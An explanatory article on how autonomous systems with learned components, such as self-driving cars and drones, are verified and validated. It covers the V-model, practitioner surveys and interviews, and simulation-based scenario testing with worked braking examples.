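# How autonomous systems with learned components are verified and validated in practice

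## What changes when part of an autonomous system is learned?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them for long periods without a human operator. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles, warehouse robots and planetary rovers. Most repeat a cycle in which sensors take measurements, software builds a picture of the surroundings and chooses an action, and motors carry it out. Engineers once wrote all of that software by hand, but increasingly they train parts of it, especially the parts that interpret camera images. To produce such a learned component, they collect many example inputs with the correct output for each, then run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs closely match the examples.

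Before such a machine enters service, its developers verify and validate it. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that it does what is needed in the conditions where people will use it. NASA's guidance for systems engineers bases verification on each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation on the concept of operations, the document that describes how people will use the product. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a delivery vehicle might stop for every obstacle taller than 30 centimetres, as its requirements demand, but be unsuitable for the streets it serves because many of the dogs there are shorter than that.

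### A delivery vehicle and the V-model

Suppose this vehicle carries parcels through a town. Its cameras feed a learned pedestrian detector, which outputs a box around each person in the image. A learned predictor uses the recent movements of nearby people and vehicles to predict where each is likely to be over the next few seconds. A planner, hand-written in ordinary code, uses those predictions to choose a path and a speed. The vehicle is invented, but its layout is ordinary. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a typical architecture with eight separate computer vision components in the perception part, followed by planning and control modules that may be learned, hand-written or a mixture.

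Developers of safety-critical systems have long organised their checks with the V-model, which *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Wu, 2024) traces to 1993. Engineers start down the left arm of the V by stating what the whole system must do, then divide it into subsystems and specify each component. They build the components at the bottom and test in the reverse order up the right arm. Each level of testing checks the level of design opposite it.

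| Level of design | Matching test | In the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer needs | Acceptance test | The operator runs real deliveries on a trial route |
| What the whole system must do | System test | The vehicle stops for a person who steps off the kerb |
| How the parts fit together | Integration test | The detector's boxes reach the predictor on time and in the right coordinates |
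| What each part must do | Unit test | The planner alone, given a person 5 metres ahead, outputs a braking command |

In NASA's version of the process, a product that passes its checks becomes part of a larger product at the next level up. The aim is to find errors early, because, as the National Academies note, an error found late costs far more to fix than one found while engineers are still analysing requirements.

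All of this assumes that the system has separate parts. The delivery vehicle is modular, with separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits that design with making debugging easier and letting engineers replace one component at a time. In an end-to-end system, a single learned model maps sensor input to driving or flying commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the appeal of this design to two weaknesses of modular systems. Separate teams may tune a detector for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and information gets lost at each handover. The drawback of end-to-end systems, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), is that people struggle to interpret what the model does. There is also less to test at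 the middle levels of the V, since a pure end-to-end model has no predictor to test by itself. However, Guan and colleagues found that many modern end-to-end driving systems keep internal maps, object lists or forecasts, which are trained jointly to improve the final plan and which engineers can at least inspect.

Either kind of system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For the delivery vehicle, that might be streets with a limit of 30 km/h, in daylight, without snow. Any safety claim covers only these conditions, so the vehicle also needs a way to tell when it has left them. The National Academies point out that this check becomes circular if it relies on a learned component, for example to recognise fog, because that component will also make mistakes.

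### How a test runs

Every test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether it passed or failed. For the planner, this can be a simple calculation of whether the vehicle stayed at least 1.5 metres from the person. For the detector, it is usually a set of boxes that human annotators drew on the images, and annotators miss people and misplace boxes. Counting failures is also too crude an oracle for safety, because failures differ so much in severity, according to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of a seminar of industrial and academic experts.

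Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what it sees next. In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recording and compare the system's output with what the human driver did. If the planner steers 20 centimetres too far left, the next image still comes from the recording, taken from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the view from 20 centimetres to the left. This difference matters a great deal for learned driving. Guan and colleagues explain that a model that drifts away from the behaviour it learned to copy reaches situations that are rare in its training data, makes larger mistakes there, and can end up in a collision. Open-loop tests are easy to run and reproduce, but they are almost certain to miss this failure because the system's mistakes don't change its later inputs.

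Closed-loop testing proceeds in stages, each of which uses more of the real machine and allows fewer repetitions. In software-in-the-loop tests, the vehicle's real software runs on ordinary computers against a simulated town. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the software runs on the computer that will ride in the vehicle, so the tests include its processing delays. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real vehicle drives on a track or on rollers while its computer receives simulated pedestrians. Next come tests on closed tracks with dummies, and finally tests on public roads, or flight tests for aircraft. Developers of a Mars rover cannot carry out the final stage before launch, because it would have to take place on Mars.

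### Four assumptions that learning breaks

The V-model was developed for explicitly designed parts. It relies on four assumptions that hold fairly well for the delivery vehicle's planner but poorly for its detector and predictor.

Engineers must first be able to write a requirement for each part. They can require a planner to keep 1.5 metres from every predicted position of a pedestrian, but requiring a learned detector to detect every pedestrian is useless, because every learned detector makes some errors and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. According to the National Academies, the set of training examples takes the place of a written specification, and that set is always incomplete.

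With effort, engineers can derive measurable targets for a learned component from a safety requirement on the whole vehicle. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* for a component that finds lane markings for a car on a US highway. They started from the requirement that the car stay inside its safe area with a failure probability below one in 100 million per hour. From this they derived a limit for perception: the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour. They then used that limit to set targets for the model, which must classify at least 88.9% of cases correctly, find more than 91% of the real markings (recall), and be right about more than 99.5% of the markings it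 reports (precision).

The chain is impressive, but one step in it is a judgement. Under a cautious model of how errors persist from frame to frame, the required accuracy was at least 97.3%. The team settled on 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors, after considering safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of offline validation. They leave the full derivation to later work. Lane markings are also an easier case than people. Shahbeigi and colleagues observe that missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk may pose negligible risk while missing one in the vehicle's path could be catastrophic, and a single recall figure weights both equally. Troubitsyna and colleagues argue more generally that safety is a property of systems, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms.

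Engineers also expect to trace a requirement to lines of code. If the delivery vehicle passes too close to someone because the planner miscalculated, an engineer can trace the broken requirement to the function that computes clearance and correct it. If the detector missed the person, there is no equivalent function to correct. A neural network's code is generic arithmetic, and the same code would detect cats if it were trained on cats. Koopman and Wagner argue in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data implicitly contains the requirements and much of the design.

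The network may have learned features from those data that its developers did not intend. The National Academies cite a classifier of bears and dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Troubitsyna and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the engineer's concepts and the features a network uses. They connect this gap with a more basic lack of theory. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how programs go wrong, and that knowledge guides what they test, but the seminar's participants found no theory of how learned models operate that was good enough to do the same. Partial remedies include tools that highlight the image regions behind a decision and tests that swap the background to see whether the answer changes.

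A third assumption, which engineers seldom state because it is so familiar, is that similar inputs produce similar behavior. Engineers can't test a vehicle at every speed, so they test it at 20 and 25 km/h and trust the range between. Hand-written code can also change behavior abruptly, but it does so at conditions a programmer wrote down, so a tester can read them and try both sides. A detector has vastly more possible inputs, and its code does not show where its behavior will change abruptly. The National Academies conclude that, because no data set can hold every combination of camera image and laser scan, safety depends on assuming that an input between two training examples gets a response between their two labels. They also conclude that some learning algorithms have inherent trouble meeting this assumption.

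The assumption can fail badly under deliberate attack. Researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects, and the National Academies reported that accuracy on a standard benchmark of resistance to small, purposely chosen image changes had not risen much above 70%. Bad weather causes a different problem. A stop sign in heavy snow looks much like the same sign in sunshine to a person, but the two images differ greatly in their pixels, and a network trained on clear images has trouble with the snowy one. "Nearby" can therefore mean at least two things, similar in pixels or similar to a person, and a test engineer cannot assume that a network will treat nearby images alike in either sense.

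The last assumption is that a small change has small effects, which is not always true even of ordinary software. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 by sending out a flawed configuration file. The company had validated the program months earlier and changed only data that night. Shaw also describes an engineer of chip-measuring equipment who found that fixing a bug could cause new errors because other teams were already compensating for it.

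A retrained detector arrives in much the same form as CrowdStrike's update, although CrowdStrike's product was not a learned component. The code stays the same and a large file of numbers changes. Suppose the developers add a thousand images of wheelchair users because the detector kept missing them. Training adjusts parameters that the network also uses for cyclists and children, and nobody can list in advance which other responses will change. In the extreme case, a network trained on new data loses what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An engineer who changes the planner can often argue that most of the old test results still hold, but there is little basis for that argument after the detector is retrained. The planner may also perform worse with the new detector if its braking was tuned to allow for the old one reporting people late.

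### What remains of the V-model

Opinions differ on how much this undermines the V-model. Shaw reports that Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks machine learning breaks it, because the V-model needs rigorous checks at every interface and learning supplies only probabilities. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, think the V-model is reaching its limits and turn it into a loop, in which data from operation start the next round of design. Wu, who interviewed 11 practitioners at nine software companies, is more favourable. He concluded that the V-model takes extra effort but is well suited to the problems they described, such as unclear responsibility for testing the whole system. His interviewees were developers and machine learning scientists, and their problems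 were mostly with collaboration. His findings therefore support the V-model as a way to divide work, but provide little evidence on whether passing a unit test means as much for a detector as for a planner.

The National Academies keep the V but change the work done at each stage. On the left arm, engineers divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, each describing a situation's surroundings, actors and movements. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much training data they need and how it must vary. They estimate the amount from a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the quantity of data. At the bottom, they collect the data and train the components. On the right arm, they measure error rates for each scenario separately, so that good results on empty streets do not obscure bad ones at school gates. A separate team should specify and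 collect the data for these tests. University of York's *Verification of the learned model* also requires that test data not overlap with the data used for learning.

Even with this fix, the vehicle will meet things that nobody put in the catalogue, so each learned component needs a detector for novel inputs. Engineers can test that detector only on novelties they have already thought of, and the National Academies acknowledge that it is impossible to check before deployment whether these resemble the ones the vehicle will meet on the street. Development therefore continues after deployment. In Tesla's process, as Ullrich and colleagues describe it, new networks run silently in customers' cars, and more than 200 triggers pick out moments when their outputs look inconsistent. Those moments become new training data and unit tests.

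Testing is not sufficient on its own either. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, quotes Koopman calling it "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". During development, engineers examine a system like the delivery vehicle in four main ways. In simulation-based testing, they run the vehicle or its software in an artificial world, where they can repeat dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, without harming anyone. In unit and integration testing, they check single parts, and the connections between them, against expected results. In manual review, people read the code, models, requirements and data without running the system. Automated model analysis uses mathematics to search for a proof that a program or network has some property over a whole range of inputs, or for an input that violates that property.

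## What do engineers report doing?

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues at West Virginia University and NASA asked developers of autonomous systems which of these four methods they use. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) came out in June 2025, but its survey ran from April to June 2019. The team sent invitations to their own contacts, to mailing lists and to more than 300 people who had published papers on autonomy. Of the 129 people who started the questionnaire, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or had used model-based software engineering, in which engineers describe a program as a formal model and tools often generate the code from it.

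Space accounted for 40% of respondents to the 2019 survey, aviation for 16%, the military for 13% and cars for only 9%. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, which covered only model-based engineering, 33% of respondents came from the car industry. The 2019 team suspects that many people who work on self-driving cars are not legally free to discuss them. Of the 2019 respondents, 45% said that a failure of their software would be hazardous or catastrophic.

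Respondents could skip questions, and the questions about verification came near the end. Only 32 to 37 people answered each of those.

### How to read the 2019 percentages

The paper reports that developers checked autonomous functions with simulation-based testing (20%), unit and integration testing (19%), manual review of models or code (18%), and automated model analysis (3%). Taken at face value, the first figure would mean that four out of five teams never tested their autonomous functions in simulation, which would be alarming for teams that build spacecraft and aircraft.

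The percentages are almost certainly shares of all the boxes that people ticked, although the paper describes the 3% as a share of respondents. Only 34 people answered this question, and each could tick several boxes. Six people out of 34 would be 17.6% and seven 20.6%, so no whole number of people gives 19% or 20%.

The share of people who used each method was therefore larger than its share of the ticked boxes. The smallest whole numbers that produce all four percentages are 15, 14, 13 and 2 out of 74 boxes, which would mean that 15 of the 34 people, or 44%, used simulation. Larger totals also fit, such as 20, 19, 18 and 3 out of 100 boxes, which would put simulation at 59%. On the smallest count, only two more people used simulation than manual review, so the first three methods are best treated as equally common. Automated analysis was rarer, with one tick for every six or seven that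 simulation received. The four methods account for 60% of the boxes, and the rest went to other answers, including asking stakeholders to inspect the results and comparing the system's performance with a human's.

A similar question covered the checking of engineering models, meaning design models such as control diagrams, not neural networks. Automated analysis had a larger share here, 10%, but still trailed testing (30%), simulation (24%) and manual review (20%). One likely reason is that automated tools need something precise to analyse. Respondents mentioned UPPAAL and PRISM, which check a formal model against a stated property. But they had used model-based methods for only 38% of their autonomous components, and they wrote requirements for those components in ordinary language more than twice as often as in a formal notation.

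Survey respondents also reported how their teams monitor autonomous components in operation. The most common answer was checking that variables stay within expected ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that a commanded action had its intended result (16%). These percentages are again shares of all boxes ticked. When a monitor found a violation, the usual response was to notify a human operator (30%) or hand over control to one (20%).

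Such monitors work better for hand-written components than for learned ones. In the delivery vehicle, a range check would catch a planner that commanded 300 km/h but not a detector that missed a pedestrian, because a list of boxes with one person missing is still valid. Notifying an operator also takes time, and the vehicle may reach the person in only a second or two.

### Mostly hand-written autonomy

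Some of the survey's other figures do match whole numbers of people. Eighteen of 32 respondents (56%) had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, seven had not, and seven said the question did not apply. Among the 36 people who listed the qualities they had checked, 83% named performance and 78% correctness, but only 61% named robustness and 56% safety. Just four people had checked security. The safety figure looks low for such dangerous systems, although a separate team may check it in a large project.

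Only 24% of the surveyed systems had been certified, whether against NASA standards, a security guide or an organisation's internal standard. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues think a lack of suitable standards may explain this. The European aviation regulator, EASA, published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, two years after the survey.

Nine of 32 respondents (28%) reported bugs specific to autonomous functions. This is a share of respondents, not of bugs, and it reflects only bugs that were found. A team that never tested its autonomous functions separately would have been less likely to find any. The causes respondents gave included failures of bought-in components and overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A quarter of respondents also reported bugs from reusing software, such as version conflicts, but only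 19% had specifically checked the software they reused.

Learned components were uncommon in these projects. Machine learning accounted for 12% of the answers about how the autonomous components worked, behind explicit rules (35%), planning systems (22%) and statistical filtering (18%). Of that 12%, 9 points were for components that developers trained before use and 3 were for components that keep learning in operation. These percentages are probably shares of all the boxes ticked rather than of the 58 components described, because no whole number of components out of 58 gives 35% or 18%. The low figure for machine learning surprised the team, but it fits other answers, such as the 70% of respondents who had used no special hardware during development.

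The survey is weak evidence about learned systems because the respondents' components mostly followed written rules. They ranked unit and integration tests level with simulation, but a unit test of a written rule can rely on a clear expected answer. They might have ranked the methods differently for a neural network. The team announced a repeat of the survey, partly to find out whether the use of machine learning had changed, but had apparently published no results from it by early December 2026.

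### A hundred testers of driving systems

Newer evidence covers only driving, where learned components are now normal. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test driving systems, 59 in research institutions and 41 in industry. They recruited people through personal contacts and email addresses from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept 90 of them and added ten from a pilot.

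Eighty of the 100 respondents worked on modular systems. Of these, 64 used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and only seven used rules or logic. Of the 42 people who tested perception modules, 40 said the modules used deep learning, while 10 of the 16 who tested control reported classical algorithms. The invented delivery vehicle, with its learned detector and the hand-written code after it, therefore still resembles many real systems.

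The two surveys measure different things, so they do not show a rise from 12% to 80%. The 12% is a share of answers about components, mostly from space and aviation, while the 80% is a share of people who test modular driving systems, many of them academics. The contrast still shows how poorly the 2019 respondents represent current work on self-driving cars.

Liao and colleagues also sorted testing methods differently, by how much testers use the system's internals, so their survey can't be used to update the 2019 ranking. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, white-box testing uses full access to the internals, and grey-box testing uses partial access, for example through a tool that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a decision. Of the respondents who tested single modules, 60% used black-box methods, compared with 90% of those who tested whole modular systems.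 None of the 20 respondents who worked on end-to-end systems did any white-box testing, though half of them reported some grey-box testing.

One respondent complained that black-box tests of a whole system give a result easily "but it is hard to find what part went wrong". Another gave an example of a misleading score. A car might have few collisions in testing because it often brakes hard, but on a real road it would then risk being hit from behind.

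Industry and academia differ in where they get test scenarios. Experts can write scenarios from their own knowledge, developers can extract them from recorded traffic, or a search algorithm can look for situations in which the system fails. For whole modular systems, 72% of respondents used expert knowledge, and 60% of those came from industry. Search was more common in research institutes, at least for testing single modules.

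It is harder to tell how much each group relies on simulation. According to the paper, 52.73% of industry practitioners focus on real-world testing and 62.30% of academic researchers use simulation platforms. Neither figure is possible for groups of 41 and 59 people, but 29 out of 55 rounds to the first and 38 out of 61 to the second. The paper may therefore mean that 52.73% of the people who test in the real world came from industry and 62.30% of those who use simulators were academics. If so, the survey does not show that industry prefers real-world testing to simulation.

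Respondents also rated how well current testing meets their requirements. Of the three modules, perception, which has the most learned components, had the highest share of positive ratings (79%) and control had the lowest (63%). This is surprising if learned components are the hardest to test. Chance may partly explain it, since only 16 people rated control. People who test detectors also have large sets of labelled images and agreed metrics, which may make their testing seem more complete than it is. End-to-end systems had the largest share of negative ratings (20%), but only 20 people rated them.

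Some testers now use large language models, mainly to write scenarios, including 21 of the 80 people with modular systems. In about three quarters of the responses on the subject, testers complained that the scenarios were inaccurate, with cars that reach 100 mph instantly or stop at a junction while still moving forward. The studies that the paper reviews used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the complaint may not apply to current models.

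### Inside nine driving companies

Interviews can show how a company combines its methods, which a survey with fixed answers can't. For *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Most of the companies were large, and five make motor vehicles. The study found three recurring activities: planning what evidence the team needs, producing and evaluating it, and deciding when there is enough.

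Teams start planning from the function under test, since parking and motorway driving need different scenarios, test environments and success criteria. They then ask which environment could supply the evidence. One interviewee explained that software simulation may be enough for some behaviour but cannot expose a hardware fault or a delay between computers, which require hardware-in-the-loop or vehicle-in-the-loop tests. Two interviewees wanted to move as much testing as possible into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

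Eight of the nine described the staged "in-the-loop" testing expected under the V-model. The stages don't always run in order, because teams go back to earlier ones when the software or the scenarios change. Road tests also take a lot of preparation. An interviewee at a company that tests vehicles for others described fitting each car with cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read its internal signals before any test could begin.

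Teams decide whether they can move on by comparing results with requirements they set in advance and by looking at measures of performance and coverage. When it is unclear whether they have done enough, they rely on experience, and sometimes they stop because time or money runs out. For release, they also consider certification results, comparisons with human drivers and distance driven without surprises. One interviewee described releases in phases, each with a mileage target. Another interviewee's company arranges its evidence in a diagram that links each safety claim to its support, but the interviewee still found it hard to settle what counts as "safe enough" at the top of the diagram. None of the nine had a single threshold for making these decisions.

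Song and colleagues identified 13 challenges in four groups. The first group concerns scenarios. Teams miss rare situations, their databases are less varied than real traffic, and algorithm-generated scenarios can be unrealistic. The second group concerns whether results carry over to the deployed car. It includes the reality gap, which other researchers have measured in experiments. Perception is especially hard to test in simulation because it depends on shadows, reflections and the behaviour of each sensor.

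One problem in the second group arises even without a simulator. Developers often build a network with PyTorch, a toolkit for training on powerful computers, then convert and shrink it to fit the car's smaller computer. To shrink it, they may store its parameters less precisely or remove some. The converted network can behave differently from the one they tested, so they have to run the simulations again.

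The third group consists of more mundane problems. Systems crash during tests and need restarting. Critical failures appear once, and engineers cannot reproduce them even under the same conditions. Logs from cars in other countries arrive incomplete, or data laws prevent engineers from moving them across a border. Engineers are also short of equipment and time. These problems have little to do with whether a component is learned, but they determine how much evidence a test campaign produces. The fourth group concerns the final judgement and includes unclear acceptance criteria, weak safety arguments for learned systems and a lack of public benchmarks for comparing companies.

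Interviewees had practical responses to some of these problems, such as adding recorded traffic to their scenario collections or storing logs in local data centres. They reported no generally effective way to handle failures they can't reproduce, to set clear acceptance criteria or to argue that learned components are safe. More testing alone would not solve the last two problems, because engineers would still have to decide what the results justify.

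The complaints about scenarios and simulation match those in the survey by Liao and colleagues. Of its open-ended responses, 59% mentioned a lack of varied rare cases and 51% mentioned differences between simulation and reality. Two studies with different designs found this, so it is one of the better supported findings about driving.

### What has changed since 2020

Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) asked similar questions across a wider group of industries in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*. They ran a focus group with eight people in April 2020, interviewed five more, and reviewed 45 papers. They concluded that conventional methods such as unit testing and code review were inadequate for autonomous systems but still took up most of the testing effort. They named four sources of difficulty: unpredictable surroundings, complexity, access to data, and a lack of standards.

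Engineers in the 2026 interviews still raised the first two complaints, citing rare situations and unrealistic simulation. The complaint about standards has changed. In 2020, one interviewee thought industry was not yet ready to write standards for testing such systems. By 2026, engineers at driving companies described certification tests as a regular activity, but one of them regarded passing as a minimum, which left open how much safer a car should be than the tests require. Complaints about data have also shifted, from the cost of collecting and labelling examples towards the difficulty of getting complete logs out of vehicles. Some of these changes may reflect who took part, because different people answered each time and the earlier group included people from health care and logistics.

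End-to-end systems have also become a pressing concern, at least at one company. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a carmaker. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five people, only one of whom had helped write the questions, rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest average, 4.4. One was how the choice between a modular and an end-to-end design affects verification and validation, and the other was how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The credibility of simulation averaged 4.2, a gap that one person could have closed by changing one rating by one point.

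The team then looked for research that might help and, from 1,389 papers, selected 17 that addressed the top two questions. Sixteen dealt with the first, and all of them were mainly about generating dangerous scenarios, although the engineers had asked for a strategy for testing a new kind of system. Only one dealt with completeness.

### Who answered

| Study | People | Field | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
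| Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues | 110, of whom 32 to 37 answered each question on verification | Mostly space, aviation and military | Answers from 2019, with few learned components |
| Song and colleagues (2021) | 13 | Mixed | Small groups, and findings that draw heavily on published papers |
| Liao and colleagues | 100 | Driving | 59 academics, and only five people from industry on end-to-end systems |
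| Song and colleagues (nine companies) | 9 | Driving | One person per company, seven of them contacts of the researchers |
| Song and colleagues (one carmaker) | 21 | Driving | One company's priorities, with five people rating them |

None of these groups is a random sample, so the percentages can't be generalized to the industry. The interviews are better evidence that a practice or problem exists than of how common it is. For example, a report from a tester at one company that converted networks behave differently in the car is useful even if nobody knows how many companies have the problem. Qunying Song is the first author of three of the studies, so they are not fully independent.

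All five studies depend on what people chose to report. The researchers in the nine-company study acknowledge that they did not watch any tests or inspect the companies' records. People may describe the official process when their daily practice is less orderly. None of the studies measured how many faults each method finds, so a method may be popular only because it is cheap or familiar. The 2019 question about bugs came closest, but it did not cover which method had found them.

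*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a literature review, found that robot developers mostly test the complete system and rarely use unit or integration tests. It also found that testing often follows no standard procedure and depends heavily on experts' experience. In the 2019 survey, by contrast, unit and integration tests were about as common as simulation. Space and aviation projects may be stricter than robotics projects, or researchers may leave routine unit tests out of their papers. Some researchers have counted the tests in robots' code to avoid relying on survey respondents' memory or on publications.

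## How does simulation-based testing find failures?

A simulation campaign contains hundreds or thousands of test runs. Engineers describe a kind of situation, turn the description into concrete tests, run them and apply an oracle to each result. In more elaborate campaigns, an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next tests. Most published measurements of how well this works come from driving, with a few from drones and robot arms.

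### From a situation to a concrete test

Suppose engineers want to test how a vehicle responds when a pedestrian crosses in front of it. A simulator cannot run that description without specific values. The engineers first decide which quantities can vary, such as the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the distance between them when the pedestrian sets off, and set a range for each. Testers call this a logical scenario. The engineers then choose one value from each range, which gives a concrete scenario. More general descriptions are called functional or abstract scenarios. OpenSCENARIO is an industry-standard language for writing scenarios.

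Some real campaigns are almost this simple. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested the emergency braking of Autoware Mini, open-source driving software that runs on a research car in Estonia, using only the three quantities above. Its lane-change scenario for a different motion planner used 11 quantities, including the number of lanes and the timing of other cars' manoeuvres. The ranges set for these quantities limit what a campaign can find, so if the pedestrian is never closer than 25 metres, no test will show what happens at 15 metres.

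Engineers can base tests on expert knowledge or recorded traffic, or write a test for each traffic rule. Recordings are realistic but contain few emergencies. Crash reports contain many, but according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), testers who search for failures in simulation generally choose the parameters themselves rather than derive them from crash records.

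Records of real accidents are useful because some failures are hard to imagine. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog ran across the path. The drone began following the dog and crashed into a tree.

### Running the loop

At the start of a test, the simulator places the vehicle, the pedestrian and any other traffic. It then repeatedly computes what the vehicle's sensors would measure, passes this to the vehicle's software, receives a steering and braking command, calculates where the vehicle will be a fraction of a second later, and moves the other actors. At the end, the oracle checks the record of positions and speeds.

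Simulators differ in how much detail they model. A detailed one, such as the widely used CARLA, produces camera images or laser scans and calculates the forces on the car. A simpler one skips the sensors, gives the software the true position of every object, and treats the car as a basic moving shape. In experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, the simpler simulators ran a test 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

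Replaying a log avoids most of this work but hides errors that build up as the vehicle drives. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured this for a basic skill, turning at a junction. Four leading end-to-end driving models planned the next four seconds from recorded images, and 86% to 95% of their plans for turns succeeded. When these four and two others drove through turns in closed loop, they passed only 36% on average, even under a more lenient pass rule. The car most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and rarely because of other traffic. In a follow-up experiment on three models, rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made them fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had passed without the rotation.

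How well replay results predict closed-loop performance depends on what engineers measure. The traditional measure is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant relation between that distance and closed-loop performance. A newer replay score, which checks each plan for collisions and for leaving the road, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests (rank correlation of 0.90).

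One exception was a very cautious system called SafeDrive, which came third on the replay score but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, suggests that replay misses this because the recording fixes how far the car gets, so caution doesn't lower the score. Training a system to raise its replay score can even make its driving worse. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), one model scored zero in 128 closed-loop runs after such training, up from 73 before.

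One compromise is to let the tested vehicle move freely while all other road users replay their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this design and compares it with the alternatives roughly as follows.

| Kind of test | What the vehicle sees | What the others do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recording | Repeat the recording | Mistakes cannot build up |
| Free vehicle in recorded traffic | The view from where it has driven | Repeat the recording | Nobody reacts to the vehicle |
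| Closed loop with reactive traffic | The view from where it has driven | Respond to the vehicle | The simulated drivers may be unrealistic |

Recorded traffic doesn't react to the tested vehicle, which matters as soon as that vehicle behaves differently from the one in the recording. If it brakes for a pedestrian whom the recorded driver ignored, the van behind will continue at its recorded speed and hit the tested vehicle. The oracle then reports a collision that a real van driver would probably have avoided.

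Scripted traffic can also fail to create the dangerous situation a test is meant to cover. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. If the tested car approaches more cautiously than the script's author expected, the oncoming car has already passed, and the test doesn't show how the tested car handles the conflict. Their program checks at every step whether the planned conflict can still happen. If not, it changes another car's speed or route, or uses a different car to create the conflict.

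They compared this program with three alternatives in six situations, after tuning every method against one simple driver model. They then switched to a more assertive driver and a more cautious one. Only their program produced the complete conflict in all six situations for both drivers. A conventional script did so only in the overtaking situation, and needed up to 30 attempts to find its best settings. The comparison is small, and a car that keeps adjusting its speed to meet the tested vehicle isn't typical traffic, but those adjustments ensure that the test contains the danger its author intended.

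### Random tests, combinations and guided search

Even a scenario with two continuous parameters has infinitely many concrete versions. A simple example shows how the main ways of choosing among them differ. A car travels towards a pedestrian at 12 m/s (43 km/h). It covers 12*t* metres in the *t* seconds its software takes to detect the pedestrian, then brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after another 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 metres. The test fails if the pedestrian is initially less than 12*t* + 12 metres away. The two parameters are the detection delay, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the pedestrian's initial distance, which ranges from 25 to 60 metres.

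In random testing, a program draws the delay and the distance from their ranges, here with every value equally likely. A failure requires a delay of more than 1.08 seconds, because with a shorter delay the car stops within 25 metres. On a graph of the two values, the failures fill a triangle 0.42 seconds wide and 5 metres high. This triangle covers about 2.3% of the rectangle of possible values, so roughly one random test in 44 fails. A batch of 100 random tests has about a 10% chance of containing no failure.

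Combinatorial testing replaces each range with a few values and tests them in combination. Using the lowest, middle and highest value of each of the two parameters gives nine tests, of which only the one with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a distance of 25 metres fails. If the engineers instead divide each range into thirds and test the middle of each third, all nine tests pass and the failure is missed. Ten parameters of three values each would give 59,049 combinations, so testers usually run only enough tests to include every *pair* of values, which takes about 15. These tests will catch any failure that two of the chosen values cause together, but may miss one that needs three.

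Guided search uses the result of each test to choose the next. It needs a fitness function, which measures how close a test came to failing. In this example, it can be the stopping margin, the pedestrian's distance minus the distance the car needs to stop. A test with a delay of 0.6 seconds and a distance of 40 metres leaves a margin of 20.8 metres. The search tries small changes and keeps those that reduce the margin. At 1.2 seconds and 27 metres, the car still passes, but the margin is only 0.6 metres. The search ends in the corner of the search space, at 1.5 seconds and 25 metres, where the car is 5 metres short and hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. A pass/fail oracle could not guide the search, because it would give the same result for margins of 20.8 and 0.6 metres.

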